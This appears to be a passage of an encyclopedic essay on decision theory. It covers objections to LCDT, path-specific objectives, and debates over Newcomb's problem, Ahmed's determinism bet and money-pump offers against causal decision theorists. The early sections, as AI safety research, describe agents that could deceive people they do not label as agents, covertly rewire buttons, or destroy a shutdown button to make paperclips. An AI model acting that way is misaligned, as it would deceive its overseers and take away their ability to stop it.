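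### Objections to LCDT

The agent's altered picture of the world can be incoherent. If the agent burns someone's kite, the cut may prevent it from revising its beliefs about what the owner will do. One commenter on the post noted that the agent could be 99% sure that the kite is gone and 80% sure that its owner is still flying it. Another replied that the graph would still produce an answer, in which the owner mimes flying a kite, but agreed that such answers could lead to bad decisions. Hubinger accepts the incoherence because it appears only when the agent chooses. When the agent learns about the world, it can use an accurate graph in which its acts do influence people.

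An LCDT agent also ignores any harm it does through other agents' decisions. For instance, it might delete itself to free up disk space, because it assumes that its future decisions will be the same either way. Hubinger answers that the rule is supposed to prevent deception, not to make an agent safe in every respect. An agent that would delete itself in deployment will also do so in training, where developers can see the problem. The commenter who raised this case doubted that developers could then train the agent to behave acceptably, since it would accept any amount of harm through other agents for a tiny gain elsewhere.

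An agent can also manipulate the results of a decision without changing the decision. If it expects someone to press button A, it can rewire the buttons so that A does what B used to do. A reply in the discussion called this open defection, since the agent has no reason to hide the wiring from people it believes it can't influence. But it has no reason to reveal the wiring either, so training might remove only the tampering that developers notice.

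All of the rule's guarantees depend on which things the agent labels as agents. If it models a person as a system of neurons, none of which counts as an agent, it has no arrow to cut, and the rule doesn't stop it from deceiving that person. Shimi and Hubinger suggest teaching the agent to identify agents the way people do, because people tend to err toward seeing agency where there is none. But broad labels make simulation harder. An accurate simulation of HCH presumably contains parts that behave like agents, and if the agent labels those parts as agents, it will misjudge the effects of adjusting its own simulation. Hubinger agreed that this was a real concern.

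Some long-term planning also remains possible when the agent ignores the chosen effects. An agent could start building a paperclip factory if its prior makes it confident that its future self will continue the work, because the first step changes the factory directly. A prior under which the agent never acts again would prevent this, but would also leave it unable to do any task in stages.

### Counting only permitted causal paths

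A designer may want an agent to ignore its influence on one particular variable, whether or not that variable represents an agent. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor, 2016) formalizes an idea from Chris Olah for doing this and illustrates it with an AI system that can make paperclips and has a shutdown button. The table shows how each action affects the button and how much utility the action yields if the button is pressed and if it is not.

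| Action | Button afterwards | Utility if unpressed | Utility if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | Unpressed | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Pressed | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Pressed | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | Unpressed | 9 | 0 |

An ordinary maximizer destroys the button and gets a utility of 9. Under Taylor's rule, the system evaluates its actions while holding the probability of a press fixed at the value its own policy produces. No single action satisfies this rule. For example, if the system shuts down at once, the button stays unpressed, so making 10 paperclips would have been better.

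The only solution is to shut down immediately half the time and make 10 paperclips the other half. The probability of a press is then one half, and both actions have a value of 5. Destroying the button has a value of only 4.5, so the system leaves it alone. As in Death in Damascus, the system expects more at this fixed point than it can get. Its actual utility is always 0, because the button is unpressed when the system shuts down and pressed when it makes paperclips.

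*A brief note on factoring out certain variables* suggests making the ignored variable artificially independent of the action. The system then no longer has to find a fixed point, but the variable's probabilities have to come from another source, such as the designer. If the designer sets the probability of a button press at 10%, making 10 paperclips has a value of 9 and destroying the button has a value of 8.1, so the system makes the paperclips and lets people shut it down.

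Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, extend this approach to decisions over many time steps. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate influence on it could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs may be an example. The designer supplies a causal graph, marks some variables Z as delicate, and chooses a default action ā. The agent then evaluates each action a by the expected value of

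U(a, Z(ā))

where Z(ā) is the value that the delicate variables would have had under the default. Everything else responds to a as usual. In effect, the agent counts only the utility that reaches it along causal paths that avoid Z.

Suppose a recommender system chooses which article to show a user today and earns 1 for every click. A balanced article leaves the user's tastes varied, while a sensational one narrows them and makes the user easier to predict tomorrow. The calculation below uses invented probabilities.

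| Article | Click today | Click tomorrow | Ordinary value | Path-specific value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Sensational | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

An ordinary agent shows the sensational article. If the user's tastes are delicate and the default is the balanced article, the path-specific agent uses 0.5, the probability for a user with varied tastes, for tomorrow's click in both rows, so it shows the balanced article. In f(y, x), y is the act and x is the default. The designer sets x in advance, and the agent's act can differ from it.

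If the sensational article instead had a 0.7 chance of a click today, its path-specific value would be 1.2. The agent would show it and narrow the user's tastes, although narrowing them would add nothing to the value it calculates. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third condition, stability, which means that side effects on the delicate variables are unlikely to be bad. They know of no general way to prove that a system is stable. They cite Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) for the related point that an agent may systematically influence a variable it has no incentive to control if that variable is correlated with its utility. For example, the content a user finds most interesting may also radicalize them.

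Farquhar and colleagues showed both effects in a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever the system showed them, and those who clicked became more loyal and visited more often. The researchers treated preferences, but not loyalty, as delicate. Over 100 runs, path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, while loyalty changed about as much as it did without them. But preferences still drifted, and they drifted somewhat even when the system recommended articles at random.

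The path-specific agent can still respond to changes in a delicate variable. In another example, a robot can reach an ice cream by a long path for a reward of 1 or by a short path for a reward of 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. A path-specific agent evaluates its plans as if the person will stay on the path, so pushing is pointless and it goes the long way. If the person has already fallen into the river, even because the agent accidentally pushed them, it takes the short path.

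To apply the rule, the designer has to know what would have happened under the default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how the delicate variables normally change, or freezing those variables at their current values. Beyond a single time step, experiments can't measure the path-specific value in general, because it combines the results of two different actions. In the recommender example, the designer would need tomorrow's clicks from a user who has seen the sensational article but has the tastes they would have had after seeing the balanced one. A simulator can calculate this, but in the real world the designer needs further assumptions.

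The designer also has to decide which variables are delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. The recommender influences users' preferences and their loyalty, and both affect how many clicks it gets. Farquhar and colleagues permit it to seek loyalty because they consider it acceptable to win users over with good service, but not by changing what users want.

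## Causal structure and the agent's standpoint as justifications

To suit a purpose, a designer can choose which effects an agent ignores. Causal decision theorists, by contrast, think an agent should hold fixed exactly what its act cannot bring about, and that the causal structure of the world determines what that is, regardless of anyone's purposes.

### The case for the causal line

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy bases this claim on the purpose of deciding. A good decision aims to produce a good outcome, and evidence of a good outcome has no value if the act doesn't help to produce that outcome. Stern also gives a practical reason. A football coach who lost on the last play could ask what would have had to happen earlier in the game for him to call a different play, but the answer wouldn't make him a better coach. He needs to know what a different call would have led to from the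 same position, because he can use that the next time he is in a similar one.

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment turns the idea into a principle he calls Fixity. If an agent is certain of a fact and certain that her decision doesn't affect it, she should remain certain of it when she supposes that she takes any of her options. He considers it wishful thinking to dwell on possibilities in which such a fact is different.

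The principle covers future facts as well as past ones. Suppose someone declines lottery ticket 17, and 17 then wins a random draw. She would have won if she had bought it, because her decision did not affect the draw. But if the company had used a different machine of the same kind, 17 might well have lost. Whether to hold the winning number fixed depends on what caused it, not on whether the draw comes before or after the choice.

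Kment also assumes that an agent should defer to a version of herself who has the same options and goals but knows every fact that her decision doesn't affect. In Newcomb's problem, this better-informed self would know what is in the opaque box. Whether it was full or empty, she would seem to do better by taking both boxes.

However, the choice of what the better-informed self knows already assumes the causal line. A functional decision theorist would object that the prediction depends on the output of the agent's decision function. The essay *Can you control the past?* similarly argues that people can "control" events with which they have no causal interaction. In its main example, two identical deterministic programs receive the same inputs, and one can determine what the other writes on a distant whiteboard by choosing what to write itself. The causal line is therefore well motivated only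 for someone who already agrees that bringing something about means causing it.

### Ahmed's bet on the past

Determinism creates a difficulty even for people who accept that an agent should hold fixed whatever her act does not affect. If determinism is true, the state of the world at any one time, together with the laws of nature, settles everything that happens. Her act affects neither the past nor the laws, so it seems she should hold both fixed. But only one act is consistent with both, so she has no alternatives to compare it with.

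In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Arif Ahmed constructs a bet based on this difficulty. Suzie, who believes in determinism, can raise or lower her hand. Both acts are bets on P, the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she now lowers her hand.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
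| Lower hand | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

Suzie can't affect the distant past, so causal decision theory uses the same probability p of P for both acts:

EU(raise) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

EU(lower) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Raising is better by $9 for every p. But if Suzie raises her hand, the past didn't determine that she would lower it, so P is false and she loses $1. If she lowers her hand, P is true and she wins $1. She knows this in advance, and a bookmaker could take $1 from her every time she was willing to raise her hand.

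The calculation gives weight to a case that Suzie knows will never occur, in which she raises her hand although P is true. This follows from Lewis's account of conditionals. To work out what would happen if someone acted differently, Lewis keeps the past as it was until shortly before the act, then allows a "small miracle", such as one extra neuron firing, to produce the act. If P is true, Suzie can raise her hand only if a law of nature is violated in this way. Ahmed shows that raising her hand therefore has the same payoffs as a bet at 10 to 1 that a law of nature will fail within five minutes, and Suzie is certain that none will.

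The bet has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, where many causal decision theorists still take both boxes. Ahmed says that only an eccentric would believe in such a predictor, while many sensible people believe in determinism. He reports that everyone he tried the bet on, in seminars and in pubs, preferred to lower their hand. The causal decision theorists among them denied that their theory recommends raising it.

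Ahmed also has a version without strict determinism. Suppose the laws make some past state Q 20% likely if Suzie raises her hand and 80% likely if she lowers it. Raising wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 otherwise, while lowering wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 otherwise. Raising is better by $2 in either case, but people who raise their hands lose 20 cents on average and people who lower them gain 20 cents. This version is a weaker objection because it differs little from an ordinary Newcomb problem, so a convinced two-boxer can treat it the same way.

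### Holding the laws fixed instead

Some philosophers, including Cian Dorr, think that if someone had acted differently, the laws would have been the same and the past slightly different. On this view, P would have been false if Suzie had raised her hand, so under causal decision theory she should lower it.

This also solves another of Ahmed's problems, in which an agent is nearly sure that certain deterministic laws L are true. She can assert L or deny it, and she cares only about speaking the truth, so she should plainly assert it. But suppose L is true and she asserts it. On Lewis's account, if she had denied L, a small miracle would have made L false and her denial true. Denying L therefore never looks worse than asserting it. This result disappears if she holds the laws fixed.

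Kment shows that holding the laws fixed leads to the same problem. He rewords P to specify yesterday's actual state of the world and claim only that the laws, given that state, determine a lowered hand. If Suzie holds the laws fixed, the reworded proposition has the same probability for both acts. Raising her hand is then better by $9, as before, even though she is still certain to lose if she raises it.

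The underlying problem, as Schwarz explains in *Decision-making under determinism*, is that two facts can each be outside an agent's causal control even though together they entail what she does. He gives an example, also awkward for evidential decision theory, in which an agent wants to signal the truth. She has strong independent evidence for L and for a hypothesis about the early universe, which together entail that she will lower her hand. Lowering it signals that she accepts both, and raising it signals that she rejects their conjunction.

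Given Suzie's evidence, it seems she should accept them. But if she raises her hand, they can't both be true, so rejecting them is certain to be correct, while accepting them is only very likely to be. An evidential agent therefore rejects them. Schwarz finds this wrong, but anyone who tells Suzie to lower her hand because that makes her certain to win has some reason to agree with the evidential agent.

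Schwarz suggests evaluating an act without imagining a possible world in which the agent performs it. The laws might specify, for example, that replacing the lowered hand with a raised one would result in a false signal. He is uneasy because the imagined outcome must be either incomplete or contradictory. L, the hypothesis and the raised hand can't all be real in it.

Adam Elga generalizes the conflict in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*. He argues that no theory that evaluates acts by supposing the agent performs them can always recommend endorsing well-supported deterministic laws and also always recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Fusco disputes an assumption in his proof about how a causal agent must revise her beliefs. She compares the laws to a predictor, and her reply relies on how an agent's evaluation of her options can change as she becomes surer of what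 she will do.

### Leaving out impossible cases

In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) keep Lewis's conditionals but tell agents to disregard some of them. An agent evaluating an act gives no weight to outcomes that she is certain would violate the laws, and she rescales the remaining probabilities. For Suzie, this leaves only the $1 loss from raising her hand and the $1 gain from lowering it, so she lowers it. In Newcomb's problem, the agent isn't certain that any of the four outcomes would violate the laws, so she still takes both boxes.

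Kment objects with a bet that also depends on a coin tossed yesterday, which had a 40% probability of landing heads. If Suzie raises her hand, she wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. If she lowers it, she wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Winning and losing are both consistent with the laws whichever act she chooses, so Kment takes Sandgren and Williamson's rule to exclude nothing here and to recommend raising. But she has a 40% chance of winning if she raises her hand, since P is then false and she needs heads, and a 60% chance if she lowers it, since P is then true and she needs tails.

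Kment instead evaluates each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts the decision doesn't affect. If an agent is certain that those facts leave both options open, the assumption changes nothing and she reasons as a causal decision theorist. If she is certain that they determine her act, an option is compatible with them only if she will take it. The assumption then amounts to supposing that she takes it, and she reasons as an evidential decision theorist. If she is unsure, she takes a weighted average of the two evaluations.

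The consequences for Newcomb's problem are large. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent gives the million a probability of one half.

| The agent is certain that | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Her act is not determined | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Her act is determined | $990,000 | $11,000 |

On Kment's theory, an agent who thinks that the past makes one of her options 99.99% likely still takes both boxes, but she switches to one box if she becomes certain that the past determines her act. Kment defends this jump by pointing out that her probability for the million, on the assumption that one-boxing is compatible with the unaffected facts, jumps at the same point. Whether or not the jump is acceptable, causal reasoning doesn't always support two-boxing on his theory, which starts from the principle that agents should hold fixed whatever they can't affect and recommends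 one box to every convinced determinist who faces this predictor.

### Restricting the theory or accepting its verdict

In Kment's account of James Joyce's view, an agent isn't really facing a choice if the past and the laws determine her act. She should therefore evaluate her options on the assumption that the determining laws are false. By this reasoning, Suzie should raise her hand if she is confident of determinism but not certain.

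Kment replies with the case of an agent who is highly confident that determinism is true and can bet for or against it. If she bets for it, she wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. If she bets against it, she loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, she should consider only the case in which determinism is false, and so should bet against it, risking $1,000,000 to win $1. Ahmed objects to any such restriction because decision theory is supposed to advise people on the decisions they face. If it applied only to undetermined acts, evidence for determinism would be evidence that the theory doesn't apply to us.

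Other causal decision theorists accept that one should take such bets. Sandgren and Williamson call them "die-hard" and ask them to explain why it isn't wishful to choose an act that can pay off only if the laws are different. Their position is not hopeless. Schwarz, in a post on Ahmed's work, agrees with him about asserting the laws but not about the bet on the past. He thinks Ahmed's informal wording influences readers. The proposition that the past "causes" someone to lower her hand implies that she lowers it, so it isn't clear that its truth is outside her control. When P describes only an ancient state of the world, a two-boxer can say that Suzie is unlucky to be in a situation where the better act is a sign of a bad past.

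### Which variables to include

What counts as fixed also depends on how one describes the facts. Suppose one statement gives the laws and the complete state of the world yesterday, and another gives the laws and the complete state of the world tomorrow. Under determinism, the two statements are true in the same possible worlds. Kment nevertheless says that an agent's decision doesn't affect the first but may affect the second, which is partly about tomorrow. An agent therefore can't determine whether to hold a statement fixed just by knowing in which worlds it is true.

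The same issue arises when someone chooses the variables for a causal model. Interventionists, who explain causal claims by what would change under an intervention, have criteria for this choice. According to Stern, a modeller may leave out a cause of a variable only if it is statistically independent of that variable's causes inside the model. An intervention is an omitted cause of this kind that can set the variable to any of its values and has an "off" setting that leaves the variable to its usual causes.

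Kment adds that a fact counts as unaffected only if it is distinct from the options. For example, an agent who is considering whether to raise both arms can't hold fixed that her left arm stays down.

A variable can also be too coarse to guide a choice. Suppose 90% of patients recover with one drug, 30% with another and 60% with neither. If three quarters of those who take a drug take the better one, 75% of them recover. In a model with the single variable "takes a drug", taking one therefore looks better than taking neither, but a patient who can get only the worse drug should take neither.

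These criteria exclude bad models, but they don't determine which variable an agent's choice sets. In Newcomb's problem, an ordinary causal agent intervenes on her act and takes both boxes, while an updateless causal agent intervenes on her decision rule and takes one.

A further problem is that an agent can regard her choice as an intervention only in a model that omits some of the causes of that choice. Stern describes an intervention as an "off-stage" manipulation, one that comes from outside the causes in the model. Under determinism, a model of the complete state of the world would contain every cause of the agent's act, so none would be left to act from outside it.

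### Probabilities for one's own options

Another justification for the causal view starts from the agent's standpoint. An observer can treat a person's act as an event to predict, but the person has to decide what to do. Spohn and the philosopher Isaac Levi concluded that a deliberator should assign no probabilities to the options she is choosing between. This would make it hard to treat those options as evidence, because the standard definition of P(S | A) divides P(S and A) by P(A), and P(A) would not exist.

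In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz sets out two of their arguments. The first relies on the idea that a person's probability for an event is the rate at which she would bet on it. Suppose someone slightly prefers staying at home to going to a concert and would need $5 to change her mind. A friend offers her a ticket that costs $1 and pays $7 if she goes. She should buy it and go, because she gains $6. She should also buy a ticket that costs $100 and pays $106, for the same reason. The odds would suggest probabilities of about 14% and 94%, but only the net gain matters to her, so her bets reveal no probability of going. The second argument is that such a probability would be useless, since she can't use it to make the choice.

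Rabinowicz doesn't find the case for the thesis compelling. He distinguishes a weak version, on which a deliberator gives none of her options a probability of zero or one, from a strong version, on which she gives them no probabilities at all. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Isaac Levi replies that even the weak version is too strong as Rabinowicz states it, but he still defends the thesis. Joyce rejects the thesis. His account of causal decision theory needs probabilities for acts because it requires an agent's beliefs about what she will do to reach equilibrium before she chooses.

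Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* rejects the arguments from betting and uselessness, along with others that appeal to agency and to decision theory, and proposes several uses for these probabilities. The concert example allows a simple reply of this kind. The bet gives her a new reason to go, so it changes the probability it was meant to measure. It is therefore a poor way to measure that probability, but she may still have had one before the friend offered the bet. She might also need one, for instance to tell someone else whether to expect her.

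The two sides may partly be talking about different things. In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova describes the thesis as being about whether a deliberator may take predictions of her own choice into account, and someone could have such a prediction without relying on it. Yang Liu and Huw Price defend the thesis as an instance of "transparency". Just as a person who wants to know whether she believes it is raining considers the weather, a person who wants to know what she will do considers what to do. They add that much of the dispute depends on what one means by a probability. The thesis holds if probabilities are betting rates, as in Frank Ramsey's theory, but one can easily extend that theory so that the thesis fails.

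Even if the thesis is true, it doesn't single out causal decision theory. An evidential decision theorist can take P(S | A) as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. But if a causal agent trusts the predictor, her probability that the opaque box is full depends on her probability of one-boxing, so she can't have a definite value for it without a probability of one-boxing. She doesn't need a definite value in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is better whatever the value is. In Death in Damascus, however, she can't use causal decision theory to compare the two cities without a probability for where Death is.

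### Causation from the agent's perspective

Price connects the agent's standpoint with causation itself. In the theory he and Peter Menzies published in 1993, causes are essentially things that agents can use to control other things. As Ahmed describes it, B depends causally on A if the two would remain correlated even if a free agent could directly manipulate A.

This theory gives causal decision theory a way to handle the bet on the past. The correlation between Suzie's hand and the ancient state of the world would still hold if she chose freely, because she is certain that the laws guarantee it. On this theory, her act therefore counts as a cause of P's truth or falsity. Causal decision theory then gives P a probability of 0 if she raises her hand and 1 if she lowers it, and recommends lowering it.

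Ahmed objects that, if determinism is true, this theory would make every human act a cause of each of the past events that determined it, and he doubts that a theory with this consequence is still about causation. In his view, we use our concept of cause to find what we can manipulate, but also to trace continuous processes, to predict and to explain.

The agency theory may also make the causal justification circular. Under causal decision theory, an agent holds a fact fixed if her act doesn't cause it. But if causation depends on which correlations would remain under a free choice, she first has to know what would vary with her choice if it were free. The two sides in Newcomb's problem dispute this. If the predictor would remain 99% accurate about free agents, one-boxing counts as a cause of the million and causal decision theory recommends it. If a free choice would break the correlation,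 causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes.

A randomised trial would break the correlation, but it wouldn't answer the agent's question, which is about a choice she makes for her own reasons.

Michael Dummett, in *Bringing About the Past*, gives a reason to doubt that causation depends on agency in this way. He imagines beings that can observe but not act, "a kind of intelligent tree". He is inclined to think that they would still have some concept of cause and would notice its direction in time. If he is right, an observer who never acts could discover at least part of the causal order, and an agent can appeal to that part without circularity. But Dummett also says the trees' concept would differ from ours. They would never have had to decide which facts to hold fixed while considering what to do.

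## Payoffs as a justification

Agents choose in order to get good outcomes, so one might try to justify a rule by showing that its followers regularly end up better off than agents who follow another. Such a result looks like evidence that its followers hold the right facts fixed.

### The argument from greater wealth

One-boxers usually leave Newcomb's problem with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000. One-boxers therefore ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so smart. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, answers that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. Their opaque box was already empty, so they took all the money there was, while the one-boxers left $1,000 behind. On this view, which Joyce shares, the predictor rewards predictable irrationality.

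Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, supports this reply with a case in which an observer puts the million in the opaque box for people with blue eyes. A blue-eyed person who takes only that box usually ends up richer than a green-eyed person who takes both, but she would have had $1,000 more if she had taken both. Wells concludes that wealth is a sign of rational choice only among agents who had the same opportunities. An evidentialist can agree about this case, because someone who knows her eye colour learns nothing about the box from her choice, whereas in Newcomb's problem the choice is evidence about the box.

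Lewis conceded that his reply need not move an evidentialist. He considered whether a predictor could reward irrational choices whatever rationality turned out to be. Suppose it announces that it will leave a million for anyone it expects to make the choice that is irrational under evidential decision theory. If the agent believes this, making that choice is evidence of a million, so the choice is rational under that theory. The story is contradictory, and an evidentialist can consistently deny that rational agents ever foresee being poorer in this way. Lewis called the dispute a standoff, and *Richness and rationality* (2018) also argues that the argument from wealth doesn't resolve it.

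Wells uses the same kind of argument against evidential decision theory, in a problem that gives everyone equal opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent must accept the box, either for free or for $3,000. A predictor has predicted whether she will pay the $3,000, and controls a light. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the predictor expected her not to pay, and off if the box holds the bill and the predictor expected her to pay. Otherwise a second coin toss determines whether the light is on. She can look at the light before choosing, or spend $2,000 to choose without looking.

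Suppose the predictor never errs. If the light is on, paying for the box is evidence that it holds the cheque, so paying is worth $3,000. Accepting the box for free leaves a one-in-three chance of the bill and is worth about $2,667. If the light is off, paying is worth about −$3,667 and accepting the box for free −$4,000. An evidential agent would therefore pay $3,000 whether the light was on or off. She foresees this, so she spends $2,000 to avoid looking and loses $1,000 on average. A causal agent looks, accepts the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. A functional agent would do equally well, because no output of her decision function changes what is in the box.

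### The adversarial offer

Causal agents never lose money in Newcomb's problem, and would not pay more than $1,000 to play if they expected the opaque box to be empty. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an offer that makes them lose money. A buyer may buy one of two boxes for $1, or buy neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction is 75% accurate, and he can't randomize in a way that she can't predict.

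Whichever box the buyer chooses has only a 25% chance of holding $3, so it is worth 75 cents and he loses 25 cents on average. Evidential and functional agents keep their dollar.

A causal agent holds the seller's prediction fixed. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that she expected him to buy box 1 or box 2, and p₀ his probability that she expected him to buy neither. Then

P(money in box 1) = p₀ + p₂

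P(money in box 2) = p₀ + p₁

These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one is ½ or more. Buying that box has an expected profit of at least ½ × 3 − 1 = 0.50, so he buys it. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

The seller doesn't need to be very accurate. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in a box instead of $3. The buyer then expects to gain at least 5 cents but loses about 5.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that most people are at least somewhat predictable, even when others can use this against them. An online rock-paper-scissors program had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

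They also turn the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she lets the buyer pay 20 cents to cancel Tuesday's offer. He knows that he would otherwise buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

Lewis's reply applies to only part of this case. Agents who decline have better opportunities, because the seller usually expects them to decline and fills both boxes. But a causal buyer also usually gets less than he could from the boxes he faces. He spends his dollar on an empty box while the other one is full, and he could have kept the dollar whatever the boxes held.

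A causal decision theorist can instead deny that the buyer should act on the credences he started with. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz prefers a version of the theory in which a choice must maximize expected utility at the time the agent makes it. If the buyer is sure that he will take one box, the other looks better, and if he is sure that he will decline, both look worth buying. He should therefore stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee which box the buyer will pick, that box holds $3 half the time, and the buyer gains 50 cents on average while the evidential agent gains nothing.

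If the seller can foresee the buyer's pick, no choice or state of indecision is stable. Schwarz finds it intuitive that buying nothing is still better than buying a box, though he could also accept that rationality forbids none of the options. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that a computer program can't be unpredictable to a seller who has read its source code. Even if the buyer has a fair coin, the seller might leave both boxes empty after foreseeing that the buyer will toss it. In that version, no option is ratifiable.

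They suggest another repair, which is to drop the assumption that the buyer has a single probability distribution. He could consider one distribution in which box 1 is probably empty and another in which box 2 is, and judge each option by its worst expected payoff. He would then buy nothing, but he would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so pays $1,000 more under every distribution. The offer is therefore a strong objection to causal agents who act on their initial credences, but not to two-boxing itself.

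Schwarz also discusses a case from Gallow in which neither repair helps. An agent takes box A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap A for B, B for C or C for A. An infallible predictor has put nothing in the box she will end up with, $100 in the box she could swap it for, and a debt of $100 in the third.

Suppose she has taken A. If the predictor expected her to keep it, she gets nothing by keeping it and $40 by swapping. If the predictor expected her to swap, she loses $100 by keeping A and $60 by swapping. Swapping is better by $40 either way, so a causal agent swaps and, since the predictor expected this, always loses $60. An evidential agent keeps her box and breaks even.

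Schwarz admits that swapping seems odd, but thinks the case resembles Newcomb's problem. The predictor puts a debt in the first box that a causal agent takes and nothing in the first box that an evidential agent takes.

### Which problems are fair

Every decision rule does badly in some problems. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which picks the act whose name comes first alphabetically. It is usually terrible, but it does very well if a reliable predictor rewards only the agents who follow it. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that no theory can get the highest payoff in every problem, but they think a voluntary loss is more serious than missing the highest payoff, because other people have an incentive to exploit it.

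Yudkowsky and Soares therefore restrict the comparison to fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor rewards anyone who predictably one-boxes, whatever their reason. A problem in which a mind reader fines people for being causal decision theorists would be unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares say they have not been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which functional decision theory loses to a rival.

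They also admit that they can't define fairness precisely. Suppose someone keeps a copy of a functional agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on the act, yet the functional agent is always punished and a causal agent may not be. This seems unfair, but it is unclear how to translate the problem into an equally hard one for the causal agent.

MacAskill objects in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that success in an undefined class of problems is weak evidence for a theory. He adds that comparing payoffs begs the question, because the dispute is about how to calculate expected utility, and causal decision theorists say that two-boxing has the higher expected utility in Newcomb's problem. Which theory makes people richest over a lifetime also depends on the world they live in. For example, if people burned functional decision theorists at the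 stake, parents should hope that their children adopt any other theory.

Demski would judge a policy by the probabilities that define the problem, as he does in the Bomb case. He adds that anyone who states a problem should therefore specify a procedure for putting agents into it. This makes the standard precise, at least for a single agent with no uncertainty about logic. But the standard also guarantees that an agent that chooses the policy with the highest average payoff by those probabilities does at least as well as any other.

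Rival standards of fairness favour other theories in the same way. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer who have faced a predictor that is 90% accurate. The one-boxer says that over many repetitions she would average $900,000 and the two-boxer $101,000. The two-boxer answers that they should compare their choices over the same series of boxes. In the two-boxer's series, the million is there 10% of the time, so one-boxing would average $100,000, which is $1,000 less than two-boxing.

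| What the comparison keeps equal | Average payoff of an option | Rule that does best by definition |
|---|---|---|
| How often each circumstance K arises | Σ P(K) · U(K and A) | Causal |
| What the agents know when they choose | Σ P(K ∣ A) · U(K and A) | Evidential |
| The problem before any prediction or observation | f(x, x) | Functional |

Each comparison equalizes what the corresponding rule holds fixed, so a high score can't justify the rule to someone who holds different facts fixed. The causal comparison can also count against both options in an unstable problem. In Gallow's example, which is like the problem of the two closed boxes, $100 is behind whichever of two doors the predictor expects the player not to open. If the predictor is 80% accurate, someone who always opens the black door averages $20 and would have averaged $80 by opening the white one. The same is true with the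 colours reversed. Gallow's two-boxer eventually concludes that the sign of rationality is how much wealth an agent creates in the long run, not how much she ends up with.

Payoffs can still show that a rule fails by its own standard. The evidential agent who pays not to see the light and the causal agent who pays to cancel Tuesday's offer both spend money to prevent their own later choices.

### Acts, policies and dispositions

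Theories may also disagree because they rank different things, such as acts, policies, dispositions or commitments. A disposition is a lasting state that leads the agent to act in a certain way, and a commitment is a disposition the agent adopts deliberately.

Causal decision theory can rank both acts and dispositions. It ranks the act of two-boxing above the act of one-boxing. But if the agent can still choose her disposition before a 99% accurate predictor studies her, it ranks a disposition to one-box $979,000 above a disposition to two-box, because her disposition causes the prediction. These rankings are consistent because they concern different choices at different times.

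MacAskill calls this approach global causal decision theory. On this view, defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma can be the right act even when the right sort of person to be is a cooperator, for instance because other people can tell who is cooperative. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly asking which decision procedure serves an agent best, whereas causal and evidential decision theory are about which acts are right. If so, the theories are not direct rivals. A more recent version of this proposal treats functional decision theory as a theory of commitments, meaning what an agent would have wanted to bind herself to do.

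The proposal does resolve some of the dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a causal agent who can bind herself to one-box before the prediction, and to abstain from smoking before a lesion leads to cancer. She commits to one-boxing because that makes the million more likely, but she doesn't commit to abstaining because that wouldn't affect her health. A functional agent one-boxes and smokes without binding herself. So the two theories agree about what to commit to in both problems, if the commitment comes early enough.

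The theories still disagree about what to do once the boxes are full or empty. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) states that functional decision theory tells an agent which acts to perform, not which algorithm to have. The theories therefore give conflicting advice about the same act to an agent who made no commitment before the prediction. They also conflict in Bomb, where an agent may have no good reason to keep a commitment even if it was worth making.

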